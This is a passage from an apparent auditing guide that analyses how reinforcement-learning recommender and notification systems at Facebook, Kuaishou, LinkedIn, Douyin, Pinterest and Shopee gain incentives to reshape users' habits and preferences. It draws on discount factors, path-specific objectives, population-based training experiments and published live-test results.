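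| Change in the user | Extra reward per day | Guardrail | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes to prefer very short videos | 1 more video × 0.1 = 0.10 | None found | 1 |
| Opens more videos with sensational titles | 1.5 more videos × 0.1 = 0.15 | Company ranks such titles lower | 2 |
| Returns out of habit | 0.03 more returns × 1 = 0.03 | None found | 3 |
| Holds more predictable political opinions | 0.2 more videos × 0.1 = 0.02 | None found | 4 |

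Sensational titles offer the largest gain but rank second because of the guardrail. They would move to the top if tests showed that the guardrail removed less than a third of the gain. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender companies have had to take such measures, explicitly down-ranking angry and clickbait content. The order reflects only how much the system stands to gain. A shift in political opinions comes last but might do the most harm, so the auditor should keep it on the list.

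The documents often list reward weights and guardrails, but they usually don't show how strong an influence is. Published experiments can sometimes supply this information. *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) cites work by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who modelled how users' preferences change over time and tested the model in Google's ad auction. Seeing a high-quality ad may make people more likely to engage with later ones. This gives an auditor of an ad system some evidence for an arrow from the ads users see now to their later attention.

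Without such evidence, the auditor can calculate how strong an influence would have to be to change the system's decision. In the notification example, sending a message carries a penalty of 0.03 and the announced event adds 0.02 of a visit, so any effect on habit above 0.01 would make sending worthwhile. If even a generous estimate of that effect is below 0.01, it is too small to change the decision, and the auditor can move it down the list.

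### Removing an incentive by design

Designers can also try to stop a system from earning reward along an unwanted path. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts by marking part of the environment as *delicate*, meaning that designers struggle to specify a good reward for it and that deliberate influence could easily damage it. Political opinions are a candidate, because it may be unethical for a company to decide which opinions its system should promote.

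A *path-specific objective* rewards the system only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable. Designers calculate it by setting that variable to the value it would have had under some default action. In the notification example, suppose the habit is delicate and the default is to hold the message. Sending then earns 0.29, which is 0.30 for the chance of a visit plus 0.02 for the announced event, minus the penalty. Holding earns 0.30, so the system now holds a message it would otherwise have sent.

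The designers need an estimate of how the habit would have developed without the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to get one:

- simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy;
- use a rule for how the variable normally changes;
- keep the variable at its starting value.

The frozen preference model is a case of keeping the variable at its starting value, which explains why it goes out of date.

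Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in Krueger and colleagues' simulated content recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated preferences as delicate but left the system free to build loyalty. All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

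This is why the method requires the delicate variable to be *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single bad case can disprove stability but that proving it is an open problem. Designers must also have a correct causal diagram, decide which variables are delicate, and observe or estimate states of mind such as beliefs. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effects, so designers also need a simulator or further assumptions. If a company says it has removed an incentive this way, an auditor should ask for evidence on each of these points.

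The auditor should also ask how the company chooses among the trained policies. An A/B test that counts all visits includes visits that happen because a policy changed users' habits, so choosing policies by its results could favour the effect that training ignored. In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues applied the correction to the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. A company would have to correct its launch metrics in the same way.

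## Work out how far ahead the system is optimised

An incentive on the causal diagram affects training only if its reward arrives soon enough. If a habit takes three months to produce reward, that reward matters a lot in training with a one-year horizon but has almost no effect with a one-week horizon. The auditor therefore converts the discount factor on the form into a training horizon in hours or days. The company may still choose between trained policies using results that take longer to appear.

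### From discount factor to calendar time

A reward n steps away counts for γ^n of its full value. If a policy earned 1 at every step forever, its discounted total would be 1 + γ + γ^2 + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective horizon. When γ is 0.9, this total is 10, the same as the total from ten undiscounted steps.

The effective horizon isn't a cut-off. At 0.9, the rewards after the tenth step still carry 35% of the total weight. The *half-life*, the number of steps after which a reward counts for half, is often easier to picture:

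half-life = ln 0.5 / ln γ

It is 6.6 steps at a gamma of 0.9, 13.5 steps at 0.95 and 69 steps at 0.99.

To check a single incentive, the auditor can use γ^n. Suppose a message today would build a habit that brings one extra visit in 30 days. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, that visit is worth 0.04 of a visit today, but with 0.25 it is worth less than a billionth of a billionth. Facebook's published range for its notification scheduler includes both values, so the auditor has to ask for the final setting before deciding whether to downgrade this incentive or drop it.

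The last task is to multiply by the length of a time step. This is simple for Facebook, whose scheduler decides once a day, but harder for Kuaishou. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo et al., 2023) describes a policy that acts at every request for more videos, many times in a session. Gamma is 1 within a session and 0.95 only between sessions. If 0.95 applied at every request, a session of 30 requests would cut the value of everything after it to about a fifth.

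Kuaishou's effective horizon is therefore 20 sessions. That is four days for someone who opens the app five times a day and 20 weeks for someone who opens it once a week, so the same setting covers a much longer period for light users.

In one of LinkedIn's notification systems, the horizon is the same in clock time for every user. Because the system makes decisions at irregular times, *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* raises gamma to the power of the time elapsed between decisions, so two decisions a minute apart have almost no discounting between them. LinkedIn's engineers don't publish the value of gamma, so the length of the horizon is unknown.

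At Douyin, the horizon shrinks as an episode nears its end. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an episode lasts one day. If it ends at midnight, the system is optimised for at most the next 15 hours at 9 a.m. and at most the next hour at 11 p.m.

A Pinterest system that bids in ad auctions for advertisers has the shortest horizon here. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that chooses settings for each campaign's bid controller once a day, with a gamma of 0.

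| System | Step | Discount factor | Effective horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, notification frequency | One day | 0.25 to 0.9 | 1.3 to 10 days | 0.5 to 6.6 days |
| Kuaishou, video ranking | One request | 1 within a session, 0.95 across sessions | About 20 sessions | 13.5 sessions |
| LinkedIn, notifications | Irregular | Applied to elapsed time, value unpublished | Unknown, but fixed in clock time | Unknown |
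| Douyin, notifications | Chosen by the system | Unpublished | At most to the end of the period, such as a day | Unknown |
| Pinterest, ad bidding | One day | 0 | One day | None |

Auditors should distinguish the horizon from the amount of history that a policy reads. LinkedIn's newer notification system, which Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, reads up to 16 entries of a user's history. It separately adds up discounted rewards over a fixed number of future steps, and ignores any later rewards whatever the discount factor.

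### Costs that arrive after the horizon

Suppose that extra messages today would make a user leave for good in 120 days, and that the user would otherwise visit once a day. With gamma at 0.9 per day, the lost visits are worth 0.9^120 × 10, or about 0.00003 of a visit today, so the policy would send the messages to gain even a thousandth of a visit today. At 0.99, the same loss is worth about 30 visits. This assumes the user visits as usual until day 120. If visits start to fall after a week, part of the loss comes within the horizon and the policy can learn to avoid it.

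A higher discount factor helps only if the data capture the later effects. LinkedIn's engineers trained both of their 2022 policies on one week of logs. A policy can combine short steps into a longer forecast, but only by using what the state records. If fatigue takes three months to build up and the state covers mainly the past week, the policy has little to learn the connection from.

A limit on the reward can also hide harm that appears late. At Kuaishou, the policy is trained to shorten the gap before a user returns, and Cai and colleagues cap the measured gap at three times the predicted one. If the predicted gap is one day, the policy receives the same penalty for an absence of four days as for one of four months.

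Designers often account for delayed losses by adding an immediate penalty. Facebook and LinkedIn subtract a penalty from the policy's reward for each notification sent, and Douyin subtracts one when a user turns notifications off. The auditor should compare the size of the penalty with the loss it represents. If each event scores 1, Douyin's penalty is at most the reward for a single return. If the user then came back on ten fewer days over the next year, the penalty would cover at most a tenth of the loss. A user who stopped reading notifications without changing the settings would trigger no penalty.

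Pinterest's bidding system uses a rule instead. Early in a campaign, unspent money can roll over to later days, so it makes sense to hold out for cheap clicks. Near the end, spending the remaining budget is more urgent. A policy with a gamma of 0 can't learn this trade-off between days, so the engineers wrote it into the way the system chooses. The policy estimates two effects of each possible setting on the day ahead: the change in budget spent and the change in cost per click. It then picks the setting with the highest score:

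score = spending estimate − β × cost estimate

The weight β shrinks as the campaign's last day approaches. Suppose a setting raises spending by 0.03 and cost by 0.02, relative to Pinterest's usual settings. Early in the campaign, when β is 2, the setting scores −0.01, so the system keeps the usual settings. Near the end, when β is 0.5, it scores 0.02, so the system switches to the new one.

The system therefore behaves as if it planned across days, although its training covers one day. To learn how it weighs today's negative effects against tomorrow's, an auditor would have to ask for the formula for β. The auditor should also check gamma again in each new version. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0, partly to avoid the errors that arise when a policy trains on its own estimates of future value, but they point out that engineers could raise it and keep the rest of the design.

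### How a selection loop can undo one-step training

A gamma of 0 seems to remove any incentive to change users for the sake of later rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested whether it does. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender might drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to cause such a shift is *revealed* if a learner with plenty of data and capacity would come to act on it more often than by chance, and *hidden* if it would not.

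In one of their tests, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot see. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round and lowers the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating earns more overall only if gamma is above 0.5, so a program trained with a gamma of 0 should defect. In the other test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero. Its best guess for both is zero, but a guess above 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. The program can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger one now.

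With ordinary training, the programs almost never took these long-term gains. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many programs in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaced the 20% that scored worst on the interval's last step with copies of the 20% that scored best, and randomly changed the programs' settings. With large populations, many of the programs cooperated, although their gamma was still 0 and their rewards had not changed.

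In the table, a program that has been cooperating earns 0 on the last step, while one that has been defecting earns −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator based on its score alone. This was more common with larger populations, which were more likely to contain an unusual program that did well, and with shorter intervals, which gave the loop more chances to copy it.

The behaviour appeared even when the interval was a single step, so optimising further ahead can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the loop also picks up a correlation, because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated last round and so collects the benefit now. They tested the two explanations separately. A different outer loop that rewarded the sum of recent scores produced cooperation only when it covered more than one step. A simple form of Q-learning with a gamma of 0 and no outer loop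 learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

The Q-learning result needed a contrived start, with one artificial memory and a fixed first state. Without these, the program always learned to defect. The result also depended on leaving the program's previous move out of its state. Defecting earns more in both rows of the table, so a program whose state included the row should not mix up the two effects. The result gives auditors a reason to look for lasting effects that the state leaves out, such as fatigue, even when gamma is 0.

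The researchers' simulated news recommender, in which Farquhar and colleagues later tried path-specific objectives, is closer to the systems in the table of horizons. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and come back more often if they like it. The recommender is trained only to predict the next click. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, selecting on accuracy, and 20 without it.

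Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. Some of this happened without selection, because the researchers built the feedback into the simulation. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders above 60% accuracy. Below that, selection was associated with less shift than ordinary training. The results also held only when the audience changed faster than individual tastes.

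### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, in which each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next one to arrive gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the cooperator. In both small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, except in a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

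In the simulated recommender, the remedy made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training, and without that training it mostly made learning harder. The researchers think it is unsuitable there because the copies diverge, so a recommendation that works for one audience may not work for the next. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be hard to guarantee among users of the same social network.

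A company could try something similar by reassigning users to different policies every day of an A/B test. No policy would then get full credit for habits it had built, but the company would also lose its measurement of the full fatigue each policy causes, which helps it detect slow harm.

### What selects policies inside a company

To judge a company's outer loop, an auditor needs to know which metric the company uses to choose between policies, how many policies it compares, how long each test lasts and whether each user stays with one policy throughout. The answers differ between retraining, offline selection and live tests.

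Retraining on data that earlier policies helped to produce adds only weak pressure to shape users' habits. Ocejo and colleagues trained LinkedIn's newer system on a week of data from 2% of users, collected while its predecessor chose most of the actions. The new policy learns from people whose habits the old one may have shaped, but it gets no reward for that shaping. Similarly, the plain learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests kept learning from data that their own behaviour could change, and they passed. Facebook's loop is weaker still. It retrains every day, but Liu and colleagues took the data from a separate 0.5% of users, so most people affected by the policy never enter its training data. Habits can still drift from one generation of the policy to the next, even if training doesn't select for that drift.

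Engineers often compare policies on logged data before a live test, and the method of comparison determines what they select for. LinkedIn's multi-objective system uses a one-step correction, which estimates how a new policy would act in the situations the old policy produced, but not which new situations it would create. A policy therefore gets no credit at this stage for changing users. Yuan and colleagues, also at LinkedIn, used a method that estimates how often each situation would arise under the new policy, so it can reward a policy for moving users into states where they visit more, as far as the recorded features capture those states.

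Live tests exert more selection pressure because real users respond to each policy. Developers can even use them to choose the horizon. Liu and colleagues tuned Facebook's discount factor on live results, and Cai and colleagues chose 0.95 for Kuaishou because it outperformed other values. In Cai and colleagues' simulator, raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.9 in a simplified version of their method cut the average time before a user returned from 2.001 to 1.961 days. If policies with longer horizons win such comparisons, the system will be optimised further ahead even if nobody intended it.

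Reward weights go through the same process. Facebook's two or three rounds of hand-tuning add moderate selection pressure at most. Krueger and colleagues repeatedly copied the best performers in populations of up to 1,000 learners, whereas a company usually compares a few candidates over weeks. Automation, such as Kuaishou's AI agents, brings company practice closer to that experiment.

A test can select only for effects that appear before it ends. At Douyin, where tests ran for 14 days, one training method gave an early jump in activity that later faded to almost nothing. A test of a few days would have favoured that method. At Kuaishou, the policy's lead in how often users opened the app grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until day 100 and then levelled off. A two-week test would have missed that rise, and it would also miss a user who leaves after four months. Pinterest compared its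 bidding system with a holdout group for two months after launch, so the company could see effects far beyond the policy's one-day horizon. This comparison adds selection pressure only if the company would change or withdraw the policy because of the results.

### An AI agent that retunes rankings every four hours

The online marketplace Shopee has automated much of this loop. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Steer*, describe a system called Sortify, which adjusts seven weights in the formula that ranks products and ads. Each round takes about four hours:

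1. The current weights run on live traffic for at least three and a half hours, in an A/B test against the usual ranking.
2. The system compares the results with its offline predictions and corrects the formula that links the two.
3. A large language model reviews the results of up to 20 recent rounds. It can adjust those corrections, and the penalties for breaking constraints, within fixed limits.
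4. A search program tries 5,000 combinations of weights on logged data and publishes the best one.

People choose the goal and constraints at the start, and later decide which ranking weights to freeze, test for a week and roll out. The language model does not set these weights itself.

This loop puts strong pressure on anything that changes within hours. In one market, the value of goods sold went from 3.6% below the comparison group to 9.2% above it within seven rounds, or 25 hours. The last figure is uncertain because it came from a quiet early morning with about 12,000 impressions. Over the same period, a measure of advertisers' return on their spending was below the comparison group in five of the six rounds reported, by as much as 10.8%. The search had constraints on the influence of ads and on how many reached the top ten places, but none of those listed covered advertisers' returns.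 Six short, noisy readings can't establish the cause, but Cheng and colleagues conclude that optimising for sales and orders can systematically reduce advertisers' returns.

The pressure to change users slowly is much weaker, because the search scores each combination of weights on logged behaviour, which can't respond to the new ranking. If a ranking built a habit over several days, the benefit would go to whichever weights were live by then, much as in context swapping. The loop also had trouble settling. The weight on orders from ads swung between 1.96 and 8.91 during the 25 hours, because more prominent ads reduced ordinary clicks and the next round overcorrected.

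Human selection extends the horizon to about a week. In a second market, staff froze the weights from the only one of 12 rounds in which sales and ad revenue both rose. The best of 12 noisy results may owe its place partly to luck, which is a good reason for the seven-day test that followed. In that test, sales per user rose 4.15% and ad revenue rose 3.58%, and Shopee rolled out the weights on 24 March 2026. Advertisers also paid 4.19% more per click. Their returns had been the weak point in the first market, but Cheng and colleagues do not list them among the core results for this test, so an auditor should ask Shopee for those figures.

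## A complete worked audit: how often Facebook schedules promotional notifications

Facebook's notification scheduler suits a full audit because its description is only seven pages long but covers the system from the reward formula to live tests. Liu and colleagues released the paper in December 2020 and published it in May 2021 in a conference track for emerging applications, so the findings apply to the system as it was then.

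The scheduler handles promotional notifications, such as reminders of missed content and friend suggestions, which go out by email, mobile push and other channels. It doesn't handle notifications triggered by another user's activity, such as direct messages.

### The completed form

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System, company and date | Notification frequency scheduler, Facebook, 2020 | Stated |
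| Status | Tested on about 50 million users per notification type | Stated; launch missing |
| Decision | One of six preset numbers of notifications, typically a day ahead | Stated; the six numbers missing |
| Related choices left to other models | The content of each notification | Stated |
| State | 50 features of the user and of the user's past interactions with notifications | Categories stated; names missing |
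| Reward terms | Weighted sum of two daily metrics, minus a penalty times the number of notifications | Formula stated; metric names and final weights missing |
| Observed or predicted | Observed | Inferred from the word "measurement" |
| Step length | One day | Inferred from the daily schedule |
| Discount factor | Between 0.25 and 0.9 | Range stated; final value missing |
| End of an episode | None: the objective adds up rewards indefinitely | Stated, in the objective |
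| Training data | 30 decisions for each user, with daily retraining | Stated |
| Random actions | 0.5% of users supply the training data | Share stated; random choice inferred |
| Overrides | The Effective Factor, which a controller adjusts towards a global volume target | Stated; individual caps missing |
| Who tunes the weights | Engineers, by hand, trading daily metrics against resource use with product managers | Stated |
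| Conflicts | The update rule lacks the discount factor; the formula and the text disagree on what the metric depends on | Stated, in the passages named |

### How the Effective Factor works

A policy that always chose the number with the highest Q-value would make Facebook's total notification volume unstable. In early tests the total moved by 10–20%, enough to trigger alerts in the company's other monitoring systems. Liu and colleagues attribute the swings to weekends, holidays and changes in neighbouring services. Retraining couldn't keep up with these shifts because the model learns from several weeks of history. The penalty in the reward also controlled the total poorly.

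They therefore added the *Effective Factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that changes how the system picks from the learned Q-values:

1. For each user, find the highest and lowest Q-values among the six options.
2. Set a threshold equal to the lowest Q-value plus the Effective Factor times the gap between the two.
3. Schedule the smallest number of notifications whose Q-value reaches the threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the options are 0 to 5 notifications and one user's Q-values are these:

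| Notifications | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.90 |

At a factor of 1 the threshold is 3.00 and the user gets four notifications. At 0.9 the threshold is 2.90 and the user gets three. At 0.75 it is 2.75 and the user gets two.

A PID controller sets the factor. The team that owns a notification type writes a target volume into a configuration file, and about every ten minutes a job compares the target with the actual volume. The controller lowers the factor if the volume is too high and raises it if the volume is too low. The factor mostly stayed between 0.75 and 1, so the engineers conclude that the adjusted policy remained close to the learned one. Its value did remain close, but its volume may not have. In the example, a factor of 0.75 gives up a fifth of the attainable gain but halves the number of notifications.

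The threshold also depends on each user's range of Q-values. If another user's Q-values follow the same pattern but span 0.01 instead of 1, lowering the factor to 0.75 removes two notifications from each user, with a loss of 0.2 for the first user and 0.002 for the second. The controller does not minimize the total loss when it cuts notifications.

Facebook can also give different groups of users different factors "based on product needs". An auditor should ask for those settings, because a company could use them to send fewer notifications to users who are tired of them, or more to a particular group, without changing the reward.

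### A global target does not protect individuals

The controller responds only to the total. If 1,000 users share a target of 2,000 notifications a day, the system can meet it by sending two to everyone or by sending five to 400 people and none to the rest. When the total falls below the target, the controller raises the factor, and some people get more notifications although nothing about them has changed. They never get more than the number with the highest Q-value, but the number that is best for the reward may not be best for them.

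An *individual cap* limits what one person can receive. Liu and colleagues distinguish their work, which concerns the volume of the whole system, from research on capping how often one person sees an advertisement. Individual limits are common elsewhere. Meta's *Notification Best Practices* for developers of games on its platforms sets a maximum of one or two notifications per player per day across all channels. *TIM* (2024) describes a notification system at Kuaishou in which an algorithm assigns each user a quota and a separate model chooses the times of day.

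Facebook's scheduler has a built-in ceiling, the largest of its six options, but the size of that option is unpublished. The engineers tested five types of notification, and if each type has its own policy, one person could receive the maximum from all five. Other parts of the system may also impose limits. Liu and colleagues mention newly enforced "throttles/constraints" as a possible cause of shifts in volume, but they don't describe them. We therefore know from the documents that the volume target doesn't protect any individual, but we can't tell whether something else does.

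In the 30-day case study of one notification type, the share of users at each frequency barely changed from day to day. About 40% of users always received the same number of notifications, but the number varied for everyone else, so the totals are a poor guide to what individual users received.

### Changing habits is a stated aim

In this system's causal diagram, one path runs from the number of notifications, through the user's habits, to later values of the daily metrics. Liu and colleagues describe this path in their introduction, so an auditor who finds it hasn't uncovered anything hidden. They motivate their approach with the example of an inactive user who has little interest in notifications. Under methods that judge each day by its short-term results, notifying this user would never be worth the resources. But they write that enough notifications "in multiple waves" would turn the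 user into a regular active one, so an algorithm that plans ahead will do better in the long run.

Habit change therefore belongs in the "stated as an aim" class and is not unmodeled. Facebook has given outside developers nearly the opposite advice. Jolley (2012) reported in *Notifications API Update* that apps that followed Facebook's guidelines by sending high-quality notifications to active users were getting click-through rates of 25% or more. Meta tells game developers to send less engaged players fewer notifications than the usual one or two.

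The reward formula makes a stronger claim than the introduction. For a user in state s who gets f notifications, Liu and colleagues define it as

reward = m(s) − ε × f

where m(s) is the weighted sum of the two daily metrics and ε (epsilon) is the penalty per notification. The metric term depends on the state alone. Read literally, today's notifications add to today's cost but cannot affect today's metrics. With a gamma of 0, the best policy would give everybody the lowest frequency. A notification can pay only by changing the state in which the user arrives tomorrow.

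The text around the formula describes the reward more loosely, as the metrics and resource use "obtained by delivering" the notifications, which would let a visit on the same day count. The engineers also write that sending more usually raises metrics in the short term. The looser reading is probably right, and the formula a shorthand, but the audit should keep both because they support different conclusions. On either reading, the policy gains if its notifications make someone more active on later days, but on the literal reading it can gain in no other way.

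Even the literal reading doesn't prove that the policy must build habits. The state includes the user's past interactions with the product, so a single visit changes it, whether or not a habit follows.

### An inactive user and the discount factor

We can turn the motivating example into a small calculation using the literal reward formula and invented numbers. Each day a user is either active, which yields a reward of 1, or inactive, which yields 0. An inactive user stays inactive unless the system sends three notifications, which reduce the reward by 0.15 and make the user active the next day with probability 0.1. An active user needs no notifications and stays active each day with probability 0.9.

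A spell of activity is worth 1 + 0.9γ + (0.9γ)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9γ). It starts a day after the notifications and only one time in ten, so the expected gain from sending them is

0.1 × γ / (1 − 0.9γ)

| Discount factor | Expected gain | Gain minus cost of 0.15 | Best policy for an inactive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.12 | Send nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.06 | Send nothing |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.08 | Send three |
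| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.32 | Send three |

The two policies have equal value when gamma is about 0.64. Facebook's engineers tuned gamma between 0.25 and 0.9, a range that includes values favoring each policy. With gamma at 0.25, the system never notifies this user. At 0.9, it sends three notifications every inactive day until the user returns, which takes ten days and 30 notifications on average. It starts again when the user lapses.

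Suppose engineers ran a live test of both policies on inactive users and added up the reward without discounting. Sending would be behind for the first three days, about level after four and clearly ahead after five. A test of a week or more would therefore favour a discount factor high enough to keep sending. The engineers don't report how long their own live tests of the discount factor ran.

The break-even point also depends on the cost of the notifications and their chance of success:

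break-even gamma = cost / (probability + 0.9 × cost)

Liu and colleagues began their search for ε at 0.005 times the daily metrics. If that means 0.005 of an active day, the penalty for three notifications is 0.015, a tenth of the example's penalty. The break-even gamma then falls to 0.13, and sending is worthwhile throughout the tuned range. If the chance of success is also a tenth as large, at 1%, the break-even gamma returns to 0.64. An auditor who obtained only the final discount factor would still need ε and an estimate of how often notifications bring people back.

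The looser reading of the reward also counts the day of the notifications, when the user who responds becomes active. The gain is then 0.1/(1 − 0.9γ), and the break-even gamma falls to 0.37. This is still inside the tuned range, so we can't determine from either reading how the real system treated inactive users.

### What the live tests measured

Facebook compared the new policy with its existing hand-written rules. The *efficiency ratio* is the daily metrics divided by the number of notifications delivered.

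| Notification type | Delivery volume | Daily metrics | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0% | +6.6% | +12% |
| 2 | −7.6% | +11.7% | +19% |
| 3 | +0.9% | +17.2% | +16% |
| 4 | −5% | Neutral | +5% |
| 5 | +6.3% | +12.3% | +6% |

The ratio improved for all five types, but volume fell for only three. Recipients of type 5 got 6.3% more notifications under a policy that the engineers count as more efficient, because the ratio rises whenever the metrics grow faster than the volume. Liu and colleagues call the improvements statistically significant but publish no margins of error. The changes for type 2 also imply a gain in the ratio of about 21%, slightly more than the published 19%.

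These results don't show that planning ahead caused the improvement. The old rules weren't learned from data and, as far as the documents show, weren't tailored to each user in the same detail, so a learned policy that optimized only immediate reward might have beaten them too. The results don't include a comparison with the same system at a gamma of 0. The engineers must have seen how results varied for gammas between 0.25 and 0.9, and an auditor would request those results first.

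For one unnamed notification type, they also divided users by how active they were:

| Activity group | Delivery volume | Daily metric 1 | Daily metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −20.6% | +12.3% | +0.0419% |
| Medium | −15.9% | +16.5% | +0.0297% |
| Low | −10.8% | +3.8% | +0.1089% |

The least active users had the smallest cut in notifications and the largest gain in metric 2, as one would expect from a policy aimed at bringing inactive people back. But the comparison is flawed because Liu and colleagues grouped people by their activity during the experiment, when the policy could already have changed it.

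An invented case shows how this can mislead. Each side of a test has 100 users. Under the old rules, 50 of them visit on 20 days a month and 50 visit on 4 days. The new policy persuades ten of the occasional visitors to come on 12 days and changes nobody else. Average visits rise from 12 to 12.8 days, a gain of 6.7%. Splitting the users at ten days then puts the ten persuaded users in the highly active group, which lowers that group's average from 20 days to 18.7. The remaining occasional visitors still average 4. The policy increased visits as intended, yet one group shows no change and the other a fall. With other numbers, the same sorting could make a useless policy look good for a group.

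Sorting people by their activity before the test would remove the problem. Facebook could then also count how many inactive users became active, which is the outcome in the motivating example. Neither table reports this count.

The two tables are also hard to reconcile. If volume fell by at least 10.8% in every group, it should have fallen by at least that much overall, but no notification type in the first table fell by more than 7.6%. The second table may cover a different period or version of the policy. Large numbers of users moving between groups could also explain the mismatch, but that is unlikely if metric 2 measures activity, because it barely changed.

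If the engineers drew their sample from Facebook's monthly active users, it left out anyone absent for more than a month. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of gap among the open problems of industry testing. Short experiments contain too many highly active users, and the long-term effect on everyone else may differ.

The two-state example also helps to interpret the test that the engineers stopped early, in which the reward had no penalty on notifications. Without the penalty, sending is worthwhile at any gamma above 0, however small the chance that the user returns, so a trained policy would probably send too much. The test's lower efficiency fits that prediction and suggests that the penalty has a real effect. But Liu and colleagues don't report whether the daily metrics themselves fell, how many notifications people received or whether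 the controller was running.

### Fatigue, opt-outs and two unnamed metrics

The penalty limits volume, but the engineers justify it as a way to save computing resources. Their introduction also names two dangers to users' goodwill: fatigue from too many notifications, and people switching notifications off. Neither has its own term in the reward, so each lowers the reward only if it reduces one of the two metrics within the effective horizon, which is at most ten days. Both dangers go into the "guarded against" class, with a note that the penalty guards against them indirectly and that its size reflects a tradeoff between metrics and resources.

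Liu and colleagues do not name the two metrics, so it is unclear whether the system has an incentive to teach people to wait for a notification before opening Facebook. They neither mention this effect as an aim nor guard against it. If either metric counts taps on notifications, the system gains when someone who would have opened Facebook anyway comes in through a notification instead. If both metrics count visits regardless of how they begin, this gain disappears.

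Judging by the results, metric 1 may be close to taps on notifications and metric 2 close to overall activity on Facebook. Metric 1 rose by 3.8% to 16.5%, while metric 2 rose by at most about 0.1%. Taps could easily change as much as metric 1 did when the notifications change, whereas overall activity would barely move. Since this reading of the metrics is a guess, the auditor should label the incentive "unmodeled if metric 1 counts taps".

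### Later accounts

No later public document appears to describe this scheduler or confirm that Facebook launched it. The closest evidence about its software concerns ReAgent, the open-source platform the engineers used to train the policy. ReAgent is archived and unmaintained, according to its notice as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, and the notice refers users to a newer library called Pearl. This doesn't establish what Facebook runs internally.

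The closest published successor is Instagram's system for sending daily digests of friends' stories, described in Meta (2022). It replaced a filter based on predicted clicks, which had sent a large share of the digests to fairly active users, many of whom would have seen the stories anyway. Meta's engineers ran an experiment that dropped each eligible digest with 50% probability, then used the results to train a model of how much a digest raises the chance that the user is active. LinkedIn's earlier system used a similar approach for visits.

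The system sends only the digests whose estimates rank in a fixed top share of all candidates, such as the top 30%. Unlike the Effective Factor, this rule compares users with one another, so it cuts the notifications that make the least difference. Volume dropped substantially with no decline in engagement. However, the limit is still global, and the model looks only one step ahead, so the system has no incentive to send repeated messages to a user who won't respond until the tenth.

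Sources differ on whether Instagram uses another method, an auction in which notification types such as likes and story digests compete as buyers for each opportunity to notify a user. According to *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees* (2024), Instagram uses an auction of this kind to control how many notifications people get. *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing in Fisher Markets and Paced Auctions* (2024) describes the method only as something that Kroer and colleagues proposed. An auditor should record Instagram's use of it as unconfirmed.

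Meta's more recent descriptions don't explain how it decides how often to send notifications. *Facebook Notifications AI system* (2025) explains how Facebook filters, scores and pushes notifications. It lists predictions of whether a user will tap a notification, open the app or turn push notifications off, but no volume target and no policy that plans over several days. The 2020 reward, by contrast, had no separate term for turning push notifications off. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes models that optimise for clicks and time spent, with a new layer that makes notifications more varied and reduces their number.

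Sigerson and colleagues report that when Facebook restricted a group of users to relevant notifications, their time spent fell at first but had risen above the comparison group's after a year. A policy rewarded for time spent, with a horizon of ten days or less, would have learned from the early loss but not the later gain. This doesn't prove that the 2020 policy sent too many notifications, since the experiment changed which notifications people got as well as how many. The paper's 26 experts also largely agreed that such reversals are rare, and that changes to content quality are one of the exceptions.

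The European Commission's July finding against Meta makes Facebook's current notification scheduler legally relevant. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) faults the company's assessment of the risks to users' wellbeing. If Facebook still uses the scheduler or a system derived from it, the Commission could ask Meta for the discount factor, the penalty and the names of the two metrics.

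## Audit systems that decide whether to send a notification

Facebook's scheduler chose how many notifications a person would get. The systems compared here decide whether to send each message, so they can also increase their reward by choosing when to send it and by treating people differently based on how they reacted to earlier messages. LinkedIn appears twice because its 2025 system replaced the one from 2022.

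| System | Reward | Horizon | Limits outside the reward |
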